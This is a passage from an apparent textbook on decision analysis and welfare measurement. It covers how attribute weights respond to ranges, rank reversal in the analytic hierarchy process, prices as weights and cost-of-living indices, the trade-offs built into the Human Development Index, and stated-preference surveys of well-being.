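With more dimensions, the analyst repeats the comparison for each one, always against the same reference dimension. The trade-off procedure provides exactly the information a weighted sum needs, but its questions are hard and hypothetical. The analyst also needs the single-dimension value functions in advance, to know how far up the scale 10 days lies.

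### How far people adjust their weights

A person who follows the range rule should give different weights when the range changes. To measure how far people do this, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, developed the range sensitivity index. It uses odds, meaning a weight divided by 1 minus that weight:

index = (odds given after the change − odds before) / (odds required after the change − odds before)

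An index of 1 means the person adjusted correctly, and 0 means she did not adjust. When the pay range narrows in the job example, the odds on pay should fall from 1.11 (0.53/0.47) to 0.33 (0.25/0.75). If she lowers the weight on pay only to 0.40, the odds fall to 0.67 and the index is 0.57. Her weights then imply that a free day is worth $150, half its true value to her.

Von Nitzsch and Weber tested a direct rating method and a regression method, which estimates weights statistically from people's judgements of whole options. The weights from both methods changed too little with the range, though those from regression came closer to the correct change. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared direct ratings, swing weights and trade-off weights in two experiments. Direct ratings were insensitive to the range. Swing weights and trade-off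 weights responded to it, but less than the rule requires.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the index values from these and other studies. The next table applies some of them to the job example, where the pay range narrows from $10,000 to $3,000 and the person's weights were correct beforehand.

| Source of the index | Index | Implied value of a free day |
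|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | $90 |
| Direct rating, Fischer | 0.12 | $98 |
| Mean in von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.34 | $118 |
| Swing weighting, Fischer | 0.62 | $159 |
| Trade-off procedure, Fischer | 0.63 to 0.78 | $161 to $198 |
| Correct adjustment | 1 | $300 |

An index of 0.78 may look close to correct, but here it still undervalues a free day by a third.

One problem is that people do not see why the weights should change when a range does. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 24 students use SMART to evaluate apartments and sites for a natural gas plant, then repeat the exercise after one range had changed. The students were told to take ranges into account. Of the 40 usable answers, 19 moved in the right direction and only one was exactly correct.

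The required changes were fairly small, so Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tried a simpler problem with 69 other students. An imaginary judge weighted cars' fuel economy at 0.667 and their weight in pounds at 0.333. The cars' fuel economy then doubled, from a range of 10 to 30 miles per gallon to one of 20 to 60, which made the correct weights 0.8 and 0.2. Of the 34 students in one group, 24 said that nothing should change and five gave the correct answer. The other 35 were told that the weights should change, but only one got them right, and most who gave usable answers moved the weights the wrong way.

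Some of these "wrong" answers may have been sensible. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves 3.3. Anyone who thought about fuel bills would have reduced the weight on fuel economy. The experiment stipulated a linear value function, which rules out this reasoning, but students may have overlooked that.

Six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, published in 1991, are harder to interpret. They used people's ratings of whole options to measure the trade-off between two dimensions. According to Monat, the weights responded to the range in only one experiment, which used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that participants could not relate to anything they knew. Monat counts the other five as failures to adjust. But if a weight is a rate per unit, such as $300 per day, it should stay the same when the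 range changes. On that reading, people's preferences were stable except when they had only the range to judge by.

### When too little adjustment changes the decision

Monat gives an example of a buyer choosing between three cars who considers price far more important than anything else. The buyer's importance weights are 0.7 for price and 0.1 each for fuel economy, performance and style.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
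|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0 to 10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0 to 10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Rescaling each row to run from 0 to 10 makes a $200 difference count as the full range of price. The next table shows the totals with no adjustment, with an index of 0.62 and with full adjustment. Full adjustment assumes that the buyer based her importance weights on much wider ranges, including $8,000 for price. The third column shows the most she should be willing to pay, given the weights, for all the Accord's advantages over the Cavalier.

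| Index | Weight on price | Value of the Accord's advantages | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | $86 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.62 | 0.51 | $195 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | $914 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Accord costs $200 more than the Cavalier, so it ranks slightly below the Cavalier at an index of 0.62 and well above it with full adjustment. Monat thinks the Cavalier is clearly the wrong choice. This seems right for a buyer who thinks of price in thousands of dollars, but someone who really would pay only $86 for the Accord's advantages should buy the Cavalier.

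Monat gave the example nearly equal prices and a heavy weight on price so that it would produce a mistake. Errors in weights often don't change the choice. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, replacing the students' revised weights with the correct ones changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases.

### Numbers, splitting and anchoring

Even with the ranges fixed, different questions produce different weights. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), 407 people compared three jobs that interested them, using two to five criteria of their own. They weighted the criteria by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off procedure and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which people compare two criteria at a time and say how many times more important one is. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants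 and gave the same full ranking for 56%.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences largely to the numbers people use. The usual AHP scale uses whole numbers from 1 to 9. When pay runs from $10,000 to $20,000, the person who values a day at $300 needs a ratio of 1.11 between pay and free time. Her closest choices are 1, which makes a day worth $333, and 2, which makes it worth $167. Some versions use a scale with steps at 1, 1.22, 1.5 and so on, which spaces the possible weights evenly and lets her get closer to $300. In other methods the limits are less explicit. In SMART, for example, many people use only multiples of 10.

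This habit may also explain the splitting bias, in which a dimension gains weight when the analyst divides it into parts. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, suggests that people often give numbers that express only an order of importance, which the analyst then treats as ratios. Suppose a respondent gives pay 20 points and free time 10, so free time has a weight of one third. The analyst then splits free time into long holidays and shorter weeks. The respondent still ranks pay first, giving it 30 points, with 20 for long holidays and 10 for shorter weeks. Free time now has a total weight of one half, and its implied value relative to pay has doubled. Earlier studies reported only group averages, which cannot show whether any individual behaves like this. Pöyhönen and colleagues found that individuals' weights did change when the structure changed.

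People also tend to give all dimensions similar weights, which is called equalising bias. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) had 146 students choose a form of public transport. AHP and the best-worst method, in which people compare every dimension with the most and least important ones, showed less bias than SMART, swing weighting or dividing up a fixed number of points. Grouping the dimensions under broader headings reduced the bias in all five methods. However, more unequal weights are not necessarily more accurate. The AHP scale goes from equal importance straight to a ratio of 2, so it can exaggerate small differences.

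The trade-off procedure also has a bias. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people in six European countries to compare apartments by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. In each question, participants started with one dimension at its worst level and improved it until they judged two apartments equally good. Sun and colleagues expected participants to stay too close to the starting point, a common error called anchoring. Participants would then improve the dimension too little, which would give it too much weight.

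Two sets of weights were calculated for each person. The first came from trade-offs between the most important dimension, which was rent for most people, and each of the others. The second came from trade-offs between the least important dimension and each of the others.

| Dimension | Trade-offs against the most important | Trade-offs against the least important |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
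| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

Someone who answered consistently would get the same weights both ways. One participant's answers about rent implied that the full improvement in distance to the shops was worth 60% as much as the full improvement in commuting distance, but when she compared the two distances directly, the figure was 50%. When Sun and colleagues ranked simulated apartments using each set of weights, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.69, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

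The pattern fits anchoring, but it would also appear if people gave extra weight to whatever they were adjusting. Sun and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of trade-off to address this, which gave average weights of 0.581, 0.299 and 0.116. Each lies between the corresponding weights in the other two sets or matches one of them, as expected from a procedure that looks for the best compromise. Combining the trade-offs makes the answer depend less on the analyst's choice of reference dimension, but the experiment had no independent measure of people's preferences to test whether the compromise was more accurate.

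### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

In AHP, adding an option can change the order of the existing ones even if all the earlier judgements stay the same. The original version uses pairwise comparisons to score the options as well as to weight the dimensions, and it rescales the scores on each dimension to add up to 1. A new option therefore lowers the scores of the others.

Suppose pay and leisure have equal weights. Job B is four times as good as job A on pay, and A is three times as good as B on leisure. Job C, which is identical to B, then becomes available.

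| | Pay | Leisure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before C: job A | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| Before C: job B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| After C: job A | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.356 |
| After C: job B | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| After C: job C | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.322 |

B ranked above A before C was added, but now A ranks above B. C is strong on pay, so it accounts for a large share of the pay scores, which shrinks B's lead on pay much more than A's lead on leisure. Keeping the weights at 0.5 each when the units of both scales have changed is the same mistake as ignoring a change of range. Weights of 0.59 on pay and 0.41 on leisure would restore the original ratio between A and B.

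Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example of this kind in 1983. Thomas Saaty, who devised the method, defended some reversals as reasonable. For example, if a buyer likes a hat partly because nobody else has one, a copy should lower the hat's score. But the analyst can score uniqueness as a separate dimension. The original calculation lowers B's score even if the person choosing does not care how many similar jobs exist.

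Later versions of AHP can instead divide the scores on each dimension by the highest one. B then beats A by 0.67 to 0.63 whether or not C is available. But a new option that sets a new maximum can still reverse the order. If job D is added, and it is twice as good as B on pay but has almost no leisure, the pay scores of A and B halve, and A beats B by 0.56 to 0.42.

### True weights and global scales

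Beattie and Baron concluded that people have "true" weights, which do not vary with context, and suggested that these may have a moral basis, which would explain why people resist changing them. Monat gives the example of a choice between bridge designs that all greatly exceed the safety standard. A decision analyst may give safety almost no weight in this choice, but the person responsible for the bridge still considers safety as important as ever, and considers only the small differences in safety between the designs unimportant.

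The opposing view is that answers about importance are not weights. Pöyhönen imagines a job-seeker who says that salary is her most important goal, but would not take an otherwise worse job for 10 Finnish marks more. Her statements are consistent because calling salary most important does not specify how much extra salary would make up for how much of anything else, which is the information a weighted sum needs. According to Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, analysts could either compare specific improvements instead of asking about importance, or assume that people judge importance over some plausible range and use that range for the scales.

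Monat takes the latter approach. On a global scale, 0 and 10 are the levels that the person considers terrible and excellent, whether or not any available option reaches them. The analyst then uses ordinary importance weights. Monat tested this on 42 students and staff with three cars like those above, at about $23,000 each. With global scales, the Saturn scored higher than the Cavalier under every participant's weights. With swing weights, the Cavalier scored higher for 14% of participants, which Monat treats as an error. A similar experiment with televisions gave an even larger difference, but one with electric guitars gave almost none. Most participants also found importance weights easier to give.

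These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Monat compared the rankings with the expected answer rather than with the participants' own choices between the two cars. The Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the Saturn, one mile per gallon less economical and one point worse on style. Someone who would rather have the $100 could reasonably prefer the Cavalier, but global scales made it almost impossible for it to rank above the Saturn. On the typical scale, with prices from $18,000 to $31,000, price would need more than 13 times the weight of style for that to happen. Equal weights on price and style would make one point of style worth $1,300, and Monat does not report asking participants whether they would pay that much.

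Nothing ties the importance weights to the global scales. Participants gave the two in answer to separate questions, and the price they considered terrible for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If someone raises her worst price from $31,000 to $60,000 but keeps the same importance weights, the implied dollar value of everything else more than triples. Monat suggests that people unconsciously have their global scales in mind when they judge importance, but acknowledges that this is untested. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat replies that they did not ask for the best and worst levels people could think of, so the question remains open.

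Wide, fixed scales are still useful if the analyst combines them with swing weighting. Suppose the pay scale runs from $8,000 to $28,000 and the free-days scale from 0 to 50, whatever jobs are available. At $300 a day, these ranges are worth $20,000 and $15,000, so the weights are 0.57 and 0.43, and they stay the same when jobs appear or disappear within those limits. Using swing weights on global scales corrects for the range only once, not twice as Monat claims, because the range sets the scale and the swing question matches the weight to that scale. The main drawback is that the model's assumptions are less likely to hold over a wide range. For example, a person may trade pay for leisure at a steady rate between 10 and 20 free days but not between 0 and 50.

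Whichever method the analyst uses, it helps to convert the weights back into trade-off rates and ask whether the person accepts them. Pöyhönen recommends this kind of interaction, and found that people who knew more about the method showed less bias. In the job example, the person might see nothing wrong with weights of 0.53 and 0.47, but she would probably object if the analyst told her that these weights imply a free day is worth $90. The check has limits, since the range may influence her choices as well as her answers. In an experiment in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more.

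## How relative prices change the weights

A price change can double a person's trade-off rate between two goods without changing her preferences. Economists rely on the link between prices and trade-off rates when they use market prices as weights, for example to add up a household's consumption or a country's output. But prices match a person's trade-off rates only at the bundle of goods she chose, so using them as weights to compare other bundles can give wrong results.

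### Why the trade-off rate equals the price ratio

Suppose a consumer spends her income on x units of food and y units of clothing, at prices p_x and p_y. If she buys one unit less of food, she saves p_x dollars, which pays for p_x/p_y more units of clothing. If she would give up more clothing than that for another unit of food, she gains by buying more food and less clothing. If she would give up less, she gains by doing the reverse. At the bundle she chooses, neither change can help, so

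(∂u/∂x) / (∂u/∂y) = p_x / p_y

In other words, the last dollar she spends on food adds as much utility as the last dollar she spends on clothing. Economists call this common amount the Lagrange multiplier on her budget constraint. A later section covers similar multipliers that act as prices in some methods of training AI systems.

The argument assumes that her utility function is smooth, that she buys some of both goods, and that she can buy as much as she likes at the going price. A vegetarian who buys no beef may value it at far less than its price. An employee who cannot choose her hours may value a free day at much more than a day's pay.

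A consumer has an income of $100 and the utility function √(xy), where x is units of food and y is units of clothing. Her trade-off rate is y/x units of clothing for one unit of food. When both goods cost $1, she needs y/x = 1 and x + y = 100, so she buys 50 units of each. If the price of food rises to $2, she needs y/x = 2 and 2x + y = 100, so she buys 25 units of food and 50 of clothing.

| | Food at $1 | Food at $2 |
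|---|---|---|
| Food bought | 50 | 25 |
| Clothing bought | 50 | 50 |
| Trade-off rate (clothing for one unit of food) | 1 | 2 |
| Share of spending on food | ½ | ½ |
| Utility | 50 | 35.4 |

If an analyst approximated the consumer's preferences by a weighted sum near each bundle she chose, the weights would be 1:1 before the price rise and 2:1 after it. The weights change because she has moved to a different bundle. If she had 50 units of each good again, she would trade them one for one, as before. Prices might also act as anchors that change what people think goods are worth, a separate effect that the next section discusses.

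Two people with very different tastes can have the same trade-off rate. Someone with the utility function x^0.9 · y^0.1 would buy 90 units of food and 10 of clothing when both cost $1, and at that point she too would trade one unit of food for one of clothing. Their tastes differ in how much of each good they buy. So a high price for food is not evidence that people care more about food than about clothing.

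### When spending shares stay the same

In the first example, the share of spending on food stays at one half because the utility function is a product. With x^a · y^(1−a), the consumer always spends the fraction a of her income on food. The same preferences can also be written as the sum a · ln x + (1 − a) · ln y, so here the spending shares equal the weights on the logarithms.

With other preferences, the shares depend on how easily one good can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of clothing to food rises when the relative price of food rises by 1%. The next table shows what five consumers buy with $100 after the price of food doubles. All five value food and clothing symmetrically, and when both goods cost $1, 50 units of each is a best choice for every consumer.

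| Elasticity σ | Food bought | Clothing bought | Share of spending on food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useful only in equal amounts) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.67 |
| ½ | 29.3 | 41.4 | 0.59 |
| 1 (the product √(xy)) | 25 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 0.33 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When a good becomes more expensive, its share of spending falls if substitution is easy, because people buy much less of it, and rises if substitution is hard, because they cut back only a little. An analyst who read the shares as weights would conclude that the consumer with an elasticity of 2 now cares less about food and the one with an elasticity of ½ cares more, though neither has changed her preferences.

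In the three middle rows, the trade-off rate equals the price ratio, 2. The consumer with perfect substitutes still trades one for one, so she buys no food. The consumer in the first row has no single trade-off rate, because extra food is worth nothing to her without extra clothing.

### Why prices make poor fixed weights

Return to the consumer with the utility function √(xy), and suppose an analyst uses prices to compare two bundles that she did not choose.

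| Bundle | Value with food at $1 | Value with food at $2 | √(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 food, 40 clothing | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| 30 food, 15 clothing | 45 | 75 | 21.2 |

She prefers the second bundle whatever the prices are. The first set of prices ranks the bundles wrongly, and the second ranks them correctly only by luck, because neither set matches the rate at which she would trade clothing for food at either bundle. With 10 units of food and 40 of clothing, she would give up four units of clothing for one more unit of food. With 30 units of food and 15 of clothing, she would give up only half a unit.

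Prices are more reliable for comparing a bundle with the one a person bought. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) notes that a sum with fixed prices approximately tracks utility when the changes are small. For larger changes, it describes a one-sided test that Amartya Sen had discussed. Suppose a person's preferences are convex, which roughly means that she likes a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. Then any bundle worth less than hers at her own trade-off rates is worse for her, but a bundle worth more may be better or worse.

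For example, suppose she has 50 units of each good, worth $100 in total at $1 each, with a utility of 50.

| New bundle | Value at $1 each | √(xy) | Compared with 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 food, 70 clothing | 90 | 37.4 | Worse |
| 20 food, 90 clothing | 110 | 42.4 | Worse |
| 40 food, 70 clothing | 110 | 52.9 | Better |
| 25 food, 100 clothing | 125 | 50 | Equally good |

The second and third bundles have the same value, but she would lose by moving to one and gain by moving to the other. A second set of weights, taken at the new bundle, can sometimes show whether a move would make her better off. With 40 units of food and 70 of clothing, her trade-off rate is 1.75 units of clothing per unit of food. At that rate the new bundle is worth 140 and the old one 137.5, so the old one must be worse.

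### The index-number problem

The same difficulty arises in measuring the cost of living. Suppose the government wants to compensate the consumer for the doubled price of food. Two standard price indices give different answers:

- The Laspeyres index uses the old bundle. Fifty units of each good cost $100 before the price rise and $150 after it, so the index is 1.50.
- The Paasche index uses the new bundle. Twenty-five units of food and 50 of clothing cost $75 at the old prices and $100 at the new ones, so the index is 1.33.

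Compensation based on the Laspeyres index would be too generous. With $150 she could buy her old bundle, but she would instead buy 37.5 units of food and 75 of clothing, which would raise her utility from 50 to 53.

In 1924 the Russian economist Alexander Konüs proposed comparing the cost of a standard of living rather than the cost of a fixed bundle. His index divides the minimum a consumer must spend to reach a given utility at the new prices by the minimum at the old prices. For the function √(xy), the minimum cost of reaching utility u is 2u√(p_x · p_y). Reaching a utility of 50 cost $100 at the old prices. At the new prices it costs $141, which buys about 35 units of food and 71 of clothing. The true cost-of-living index is therefore √2, or about 1.41.

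The Laspeyres index is too high because it assumes she will not replace any food with clothing when food becomes more expensive. The Paasche index is too low because it assumes she would have bought the new bundle at the old prices, for $75, when she could have reached the same utility for $71. The Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of the two, is also √2. This match is exact for √(xy) but not for every utility function.

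In this example the true index is 1.41 at every standard of living. In 1974 the economists Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy showed that the true index is generally the same at every standard of living only if the person's preferences are homothetic, meaning that multiplying every quantity in two bundles by the same factor never changes which bundle she prefers. At given prices, people with the same homothetic preferences therefore spend the same share of their income on each good, whatever their income.

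Real households don't behave this way, since poorer ones typically spend a larger share of their income on food. Suppose everyone needs 20 units of food to survive and has the utility function √((x − 20)y), where x is the quantity of food and y is the quantity of the other good. When both goods cost $1 per unit, someone with an income of $40 spends 75% of it on food, while someone with $200 spends 55%. If the price of food doubles, the first person needs $68.30 to be as well off as before, and the second needs $294.60. The cost of living has risen by 71% for the poorer person and 47% for the richer one, so a single official inflation rate can't be correct for both, even though their preferences are identical.

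### Money-metric utility

Money-metric utility is the least a person would have to spend, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as she is with a given bundle. It avoids the mistake made in comparing the two unchosen bundles. When both goods cost $1, money-metric utility is $40 for the bundle of 10 food and 40 clothing, and $42.40 for the bundle of 30 food and 15 clothing. When food costs $2, the figures are $56.60 and $60. The second bundle, which she prefers, scores higher in both cases.

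Changing the reference prices can change how large the differences between bundles look, but not how one person ranks them, because a higher utility always costs more. In the example with a survival need of 20 units of food, when food costs $1, the richer person's standard of living is worth $200 and the poorer person's is worth $40, a ratio of 5. When food costs $2, the values are $294.60 and $68.30, a ratio of 4.3.

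When people have different tastes, the choice of reference prices can also determine who counts as better off. Suppose that when both goods cost $1, Anna has $100 and spends three quarters of it on food, while Ben has $120 and spends one quarter on food. Both have product utility functions, so these shares never change.

| Reference price of food | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | $120 |
| $2 | $168 | $143 |

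Ben is better off than Anna at the first reference price but worse off at the second, although each person's situation and ranking of bundles are the same in every row. Actual market prices differ between countries and decades, so an analyst who compares people across them still has to choose one set of prices as the reference.

A similar method works for things that people cannot buy. The second section measured a job's utility by the salary at which a job with 10 free days would be exactly as good. That salary is a money metric in which 10 free days replaces the reference price. For health, the analyst could ask what income, combined with good health, would leave a person as well off as she is now.

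### Choosing weights for an index of well-being

Indices of national well-being combine achievements such as income, health and education, most of which have no market price. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, analyse a broad family of them. Each index first transforms every achievement xᵢ into a score Iᵢ(xᵢ), for example by taking a logarithm, and then combines the scores with weights wᵢ and a parameter β that controls substitution. The elasticity of substitution between scores is 1/(1 − β). The rate at which the index trades dimension 2 for one more unit of dimension 1 is

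(w₁/w₂) × (I₁′/I₂′) × (I₂/I₁)^(1−β)

where I′ is the slope of a transformation. The ratio of the weights is only the first of three factors. It equals the trade-off rate everywhere only in special cases, such as a plain weighted sum whose transformations have the same constant slope. Two indices with equal weights can therefore imply very different values for a year of schooling.

Decancq and Lugo sort methods for choosing weights into three classes. Data-driven methods use only the distribution of achievements, normative methods use only value judgements, and hybrid methods use both.

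| Class | Method | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Frequency | How common each deprivation is |
| Data-driven | Statistical | Correlations among the indicators |
| Data-driven | Most favourable | Whatever weights give each person or country its best score |
| Normative | Equal or arbitrary | The analyst's choice |
| Normative | Expert opinion | A panel's judgements of importance |
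| Normative | Price-based | Market prices, or estimates of what people would pay |
| Hybrid | Stated preference | Answers from the population |
| Hybrid | Hedonic | The statistical relation between achievements and life satisfaction |

According to Decancq and Lugo, data-driven methods try to derive what ought to count from facts, which David Hume argued is impossible. For example, a country may score well on a dimension because progress there is cheap, but that is no reason to give the dimension more weight. Normative methods risk paternalism, because they judge people's lives by someone else's values. Hybrid methods reduce both problems but need data that few surveys collect.

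Price-based weights are hard to classify as normative. By Decancq and Lugo's own criterion, normative weights should stay the same when achievements change but valuations do not. But the price of food in terms of clothing, or of health in terms of income, depends on how much of each people have. Decancq and Lugo also report James Foster and Amartya Sen's objection that prices are not constructed for comparing well-being. The case of Anna and Ben supports this objection, since which of them ranks as better off depends on which set of prices the analyst picks.

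The choice of weights can greatly change a ranking. Decancq and Lugo describe a 1987 study that ranked 329 American metropolitan areas by climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 of the areas could rank first, 150 could rank last, and 59 could rank either first or last. An analyst can use a range of weights and rank one place above another only if it scores higher under every set of weights in the range. Like the set of utility functions in the second section, this leaves some pairs unranked.

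The form of the index also determines whether changes of scale matter. *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (Decancq and Lugo, 2008) cites a result by Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch for achievements with a natural zero, such as income. Within this family of indices, only a geometric mean, which multiplies the achievements instead of adding them, always keeps the same ranking when the analyst changes the units of each dimension separately. For example, multiplying every income by 1,000 multiplies every country's index by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. However, a zero on one dimension makes the whole index zero, so it matters a lot where zero is set.

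### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, education and the logarithm of income per person, with equal weights. In 2010 the index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

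In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) worked out what the new formula implied about the value of life by calculating how much extra income per person would keep each country's index constant if life expectancy fell by one year.

| Country | Implied value of one year of life expectancy | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 a year | Less than 0.3% |
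| Liberia | $5.51 a year | 1.7% |
| Richest countries | About $9,000 a year | About 10% |

By this measure, a policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year but shortened life expectancy by a year would count as progress in human development.

The formula shows where such a low figure comes from. The 2010 index measured life expectancy L from a minimum of 20 years and income Y from a minimum of $163. With a geometric mean, the implied price of a year of life is

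Y · ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

Zimbabwe's income per person was about $176 and its life expectancy was 47 years, which made an extra year of life worth about 50 cents of income in the index. Its income score was almost zero because its income was so close to the minimum, so a few more cents raised that score by a large percentage. With an arithmetic mean, a year of life would be worth the same percentage of income in every country. Ravallion found that the switch from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

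The price of a year of life can reasonably rise with income, since richer people can afford to pay more for a longer life. A change of position alone would produce this pattern. But in the index, a year of life was worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, while average income was only 460 times as high. Even if what people would pay did rise that steeply, an index of human development need not give a year of life in Zimbabwe so little weight.

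By contrast, the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, as Ravallion (2012) reports in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. Three equal weights therefore implied a very low monetary value for one dimension in poor countries and a very high one for education.

Francisco Rodriguez defended the index by arguing that such trade-offs are not relevant to it and that it is incorrect even to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this is hard to reconcile with Rodriguez's criticism of the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. Ravallion's reply seems right, because any formula that can rise when income goes up and life expectancy goes down has a trade-off rate, whether or not its designers state it.

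Sensible trade-offs do not guarantee a sensible ranking, though. Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with an index from a family devised by Satya Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the Chakravarty indices have clearly better trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less plausibly. It traces each fault to a particular assumption and shows how to construct an index that makes neither.

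### Weights from stated preferences

Researchers can ask people to make trade-offs and estimate the weights from their answers, instead of choosing a formula and checking its implied prices. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. Their main analysis used 4,608 Americans' answers to an online survey. Each person made 30 hypothetical choices between two options that differed on two to six aspects, and said how strongly they preferred the option they chose. For example, one option might rate "somewhat higher" on health and the other "much higher" on freedom.

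Because the survey varied the aspects at random, a regression could estimate how much each influenced the choices. A coefficient of 0.46 means that moving an aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other shifted the average answer by 46% of the response scale.

| Aspect in personal choices | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 |
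| Having a meaningful life | 0.32 |
| Feeling that what you do is worthwhile | 0.28 |
| Absence of pain | 0.24 |
| Not feeling anxious | 0.13 |

Health, financial security and life satisfaction also ranked near the top, while social status and power over others came last, with coefficients near or below zero. The British statistics office asks about both anxiety and whether life feels worthwhile. An index that weighted the two questions equally would give anxiety about twice as much weight, relative to a worthwhile life, as these respondents did.

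The weights also depended on whether people were choosing for themselves or voting on a national policy. Freedom from corruption and abuse of power appeared only in the policy questions, where its coefficient of 0.39 was one of the highest, compared with 0.24 for equality of opportunity and 0.16 for equality of income. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives, so an average of their weights would represent neither group well.

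The estimates have two weaknesses as weights. People may say what sounds admirable, which could explain the low rank of status. The phrase "much higher" also does not specify an amount, so a person may imagine a large improvement in her family's well-being and a small one in her anxiety. The coefficients would then partly reflect the sizes she imagined, as the importance ratings in the previous section do.

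Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, used numbers to address the second weakness. Their 3,358 respondents rated their current level of aspects of life from 0 to 100. Together they then made more than a million choices between changes of one to eight points from those levels, such as four more points of one aspect or five more of another. Across 126 aspects, the health of one's children had the highest value per point, at 67 times the average. Other aspects of family, finances and health typically had 5 to 20 times the average, and life satisfaction had only about twice the average.

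Respondents still define for themselves what a point on the scale means. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues compare the problem to asking whether people value grapes or watermelons more, which may depend on whether the unit is a piece of fruit or a pound. A dollar's worth is a natural unit for goods with prices, but family relationships have no such unit. When the researchers used standard deviations instead of points, their main conclusions stayed largely the same, because aspects differed in value far more than the choice of unit could explain. They also found that ratings of how socially desirable each aspect sounds explained only 15% of the variation in the estimated values.

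Because these values are trade-off rates at people's current levels, they will change as people's lives change. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments repeat such surveys regularly, just as statisticians regularly re-survey prices. An index that keeps the first survey's weights for decades could, like the price-based sums above, rise while people became worse off.

Data on current levels also help to explain why people's weights differ. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues distinguish differences in supply, where one person finds an aspect harder to obtain, from differences in demand, where she cares about it more. If health is hard to obtain, a person will have little of it and value each extra point highly. If she instead cares more about health than other people do, she will sacrifice other things for it and may have both a high level and a high value per point.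 Older respondents valued physical health more than younger ones, which the researchers attribute mainly to supply, because health declines with age. The value of calm, freedom from stress and time with loved ones varied little with age, which counts against the theory that people's priorities shift towards such things as they grow old.

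## Whether people's trade-offs are stable across contexts

A person's trade-off rate can change with prices, or with what she already has, while her preferences stay the same. To show that context changes her preferences, an experimenter must keep two options and their outcomes fixed, change something that should not matter to her, and find that she ranks the two options differently. Researchers have mostly tried adding an option that few people want, asking for the same comparison in another form, and mentioning an arbitrary number.

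People also answer inconsistently for no particular reason, so most experiments compare how often people choose each option. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* sets out two conditions on these frequencies. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that a new option leave the odds of choosing x over y unchanged. Regularity is weaker and requires only that a new option never make x more popular:

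P(x | larger set) ≤ P(x | smaller set)

Random error alone can't make people's choices violate regularity. Suppose a person's value for each option is a fixed number plus a random error that doesn't depend on what else is available. Whenever she values x most among x, y and z, she also values x more than y, so she would have chosen x from x and y alone. She therefore can't choose x more often from the three than from the two. If people do, the third option must have affected how they valued or compared the other two.

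### The attraction effect

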